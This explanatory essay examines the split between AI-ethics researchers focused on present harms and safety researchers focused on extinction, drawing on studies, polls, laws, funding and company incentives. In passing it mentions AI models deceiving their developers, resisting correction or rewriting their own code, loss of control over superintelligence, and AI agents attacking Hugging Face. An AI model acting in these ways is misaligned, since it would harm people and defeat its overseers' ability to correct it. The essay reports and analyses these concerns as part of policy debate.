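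People often call one side of this dispute "near-term" and the other "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that these words mix four different questions: how capable the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The answers do not always go together, as some common worries show:

| Worry | AI needed | When | Certainty | Scale |
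|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Existing | Now | Documented | One person at a time |
| Widespread job loss | Existing or somewhat better | Coming years | Disputed | Millions of people |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Existing or somewhat better | Possibly soon | Uncertain | Possibly billions |
| Permanent dictatorship built on surveillance | Partly existing | Could last for centuries | Speculative | Whole countries or the world |
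| Loss of control over superintelligence | Far beyond human ability | Disputed, possibly soon | Speculative | Everyone |

It is hard to say how much attention "present harms" receive without first deciding which worries to count. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years is worried about the near future. Face recognition already exists, but a government that used it to crush all opposition might stay in power for generations.

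Researchers also differ in how abstractly they think. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compared research on AI safety, on fairness, and on robots and vehicles that work around people. Safety researchers reason in the most general terms, often about any machine that pursues a goal, while fairness researchers study particular models trained on imperfect data. People who work on driverless cars do some of both, because they have to stop a car from hitting someone today and also study how thousands of driverless cars would change a city's traffic. Andrus and colleagues thought the three fields overlapped substantially but rarely learned from one another.

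### Proposals for working together

Several people had tried to end the quarrel before it became so public. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018) proposed that the important division was between people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who want it to benefit society. Those worried about discrimination and those worried about extinction both belong to the second group, so they could work together to change the habits of the first. Baum expected that emphasising existing AI would often help, because more researchers and officials cared about it.

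Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about the language of an AI race, called the divide a mistake in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019). They wanted more attention to how the two sets of concerns connect. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives some technical examples of these connections. Ethicists who want a lender to explain its decisions and safety researchers who want to see how a model reasons are both trying to understand opaque software. Both communities also study how people can reliably supervise complex systems.

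In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made the most practical proposal. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. For example, one person might support independent audits of AI to catch discrimination, and another to catch a model that deceives its developers. They can campaign for the same law without settling whose worry is more important, at least until someone has to specify what the auditors should look for.

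Despite these proposals, *Mind the Gap!* found in 2025 that safety and ethics researchers still worked separately, and attributed this to deep disagreements about risk, evidence and moral priority. Safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethicists treat it as a problem of justice. Ethicists also think extinction research uses up scarce talent and money, and safety researchers doubt that the ethicists' recommendations are feasible.

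*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) proposes a different way of dividing opinion, based on how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the things that slow its effects, such as regulation and the time organisations need to change. Some people expect superintelligence to overcome these obstacles. The paper places many AI executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower AI progress as the main way to stay safe. Others treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

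Kapoor and colleagues reject both positions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Believers in superintelligence may ignore the trials and defenders of the status quo may only point them out, whereas Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether drug testing could become faster. They also want society to become better at withstanding harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. That could suit both sides of the older dispute, since better computer security makes a hospital safer from both ordinary criminals and an out-of-control AI.

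Their plan works only if institutions have time to change, and they may not have it if AI takes over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and have begun to test for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents. Amodei, by contrast, thinks AI began to speed up AI research drastically in the summer of 2026. Both could be right, because agents might save researchers a lot of time on well-defined tasks before they can write a good paper alone.

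### Public concern

The best test of the first claim comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

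Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

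Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The critics' claim, however, is about present harms, and there the same headlines had these effects:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
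| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

With so many comparisons, some will look meaningful by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly more than chance, and it goes against the critics' claim. The fall of 0.42, which the critics would predict, very narrowly missed the usual standard of evidence. It did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every harm instead of one. But half the people in the May experiment were British and everyone in June was American, so there could still be a small effect in Britain.

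In every group, people thought AI more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and thought those harms more likely.

The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines once. They cannot show the effects of years of coverage, or of an editor with room for one story choosing extinction over a wrongful arrest. People can also rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but voters and campaign donors often have to choose. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is more cautious than the paper's title.

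Some campaigners have the opposite complaint, that extinction messages do too little to raise concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI grows when campaigners talk about harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign groups, so they have a professional interest in what persuades people. If they are right, extinction competes poorly with these harms for the public's attention.

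Extinction drew much more attention in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest at the race to superintelligence. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a poll in which 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job loss within ten years. One poll cannot show what voters would have thought without the warnings about extinction, but they had clearly not stopped worrying about job loss.

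So the first claim is probably wrong about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't show what happens to official agendas, funding and regulation, where people have to choose between problems.

### Laws and official documents

Ethics was well established in official documents on AI before ministers began discussing extinction. Campos and Schiff write that the AI ethics movement had unusual success for a new area of technology policy, and that government documents on AI overwhelmingly include large sections on ethics. They rely on an earlier study by Schiff and give no count of their own. A long section on ethics can also have little substance. But the finding makes it hard to argue that existential-risk researchers kept present harms off the agenda in those years.

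The laws and orders of 2023 mostly added rules about extreme risks to rules about present harms. Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold for large models and directed agencies to address discrimination, fraud, privacy and the effects on workers. The EU's negotiators added duties for the most capable models to a law that already covered hiring and policing. Trump then revoked all of Biden's order in favor of deregulation, which removed both kinds of protection.

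The Bletchley summit is a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks were about subjects such as misuse and loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms. That is a fair reason to divide the work, but the division helps only if ministers give those processes as much time.

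Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that competing stories about AI narrow the choices governments consider. They compared texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR and looked for similar assumptions in policy. In their view, the American compute threshold reduced governance to containing a technology and sidelined its effects on work and the economy. That is a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but other parts of the executive order that set it dealt with workers. They also found that Britain's AI Security Institute covers bias and social effects as well as catastrophe, and that policy in Brazil, Russia and China is mainly about development or national power.

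Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these stories reach policymakers, and they did not measure whether one subject had displaced another. Measuring that would require comparing how much time legislators spent on discrimination before and after 2023, and allowing for everything else that changed.

An Illinois law comes closest to what the critics describe. In July 2026 the governor signed SB 315, which the Chicago Crusader's editorial *Outlaw AI's 'Jim Code' Now* calls the first American law to require independent AI audits. According to the editorial, the auditors will look only for catastrophic dangers. The newspaper agrees with people who warn about superintelligence, but says the audits should also cover lenders and police. As an example of someone harmed by face recognition, it cites Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant. Illinois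 has a separate law against biased hiring software, but the newspaper says it only requires employers to tell people about the software.

Supporters of audits had found something they could agree on, much as Stix and Maas recommended, and the stronger rule then covered catastrophic risks. But we do not know that Illinois would have required discrimination audits if nobody had talked about extinction, and it might have required no audits.

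### Research and money

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of published research, suggests that "AI safety" was never mainly about extinction. The two researchers searched two large databases of academic papers for work on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and followed references from 11 influential papers. They selected 383 of the almost 2,800 results and sorted them by the risk each addressed.

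The largest group was about noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a blurred road sign that a program might misread. Many others were about how to monitor systems and understand their decisions. The smallest of the eight groups, on undesirable behaviour, included the questions closest to MIRI's work, such as whether a machine would let people correct it and what might happen if it could rewrite its own code.

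Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research grew out of ordinary engineering, and worry that identifying it with extinction drives away people who would otherwise help. But their search method favoured this result. They searched for "robust", a common word in engineering papers, and left out the online forums and most of the unpublished papers where existential-risk researchers often write. The search also ended in November 2023, too early to include much of the research that followed ChatGPT. Their results show that a lot of practical safety work continued alongside the talk of extinction, but not how much more there would have been without it. They also did not set out to count research on discrimination.

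The difference in money is easier to see. Müller and Spielkamp cite a figure of $336 million for Open Philanthropy's grants to AI safety. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation, a large funder of work on present harms, gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. That was still a large increase on the foundation's 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years, and it came three months after the statement on extinction. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for AI work that would include present harms.

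If Open Philanthropy had not funded AI safety, it would probably not have given the money to discrimination research, because it chose its AI grants for their bearing on transformative AI. Pandemics and global health, two of its other large causes, are more likely to have lost money to AI safety. *Mind the Gap!* describes research on AI safety and research on present harms as siloed, which also suggests that few established researchers switched between them. Displacement is more plausible among new graduates, because a student who cares about AI's effects on society can take only one job, and existential-risk specialists had more fellowships to offer.

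So far there is little evidence that work on present harms lost laws or grants it already had. The evidence better supports a version of the second claim in which extreme risks got a larger share of new initiatives and funding, including a summit, an audit law and a great deal of private money.

### What the companies gained

Critics argue that talk of extinction could help AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful, which may attract investors. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that discussing what future machines might decide to do also draws attention away from what their makers are choosing to do now. Müller and Spielkamp add that the risk of extinction doesn't threaten any company's near-term income, because profits are safe unless AI escapes control, at which point they would no longer matter to anyone.

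A company might be happy to talk about extinction, but rules meant to prevent it can cost the company money now. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed audits and liability. Warnings can also harm these companies, as when Public Citizen used their leaders' words against them in a lawsuit.

According to thezvi, AI companies discourage current employees from sharing their personal views on existential risk publicly, and some employees have resigned so that they could speak. That would be strange if the companies saw such talk mainly as advertising. But the companies may just want to control the message, since their chief executives often talk about the risk.

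The third claim is partly right. Signing the 2023 statement on extinction made company leaders look responsible and required nothing of them at the time. The same companies have usually resisted proposals about catastrophic risk that included audits or liability, much as they would resist a costly rule about discrimination. But concern about extinction did not start as marketing, because Good, Joy and Bostrom published their warnings years before DeepMind or OpenAI existed.
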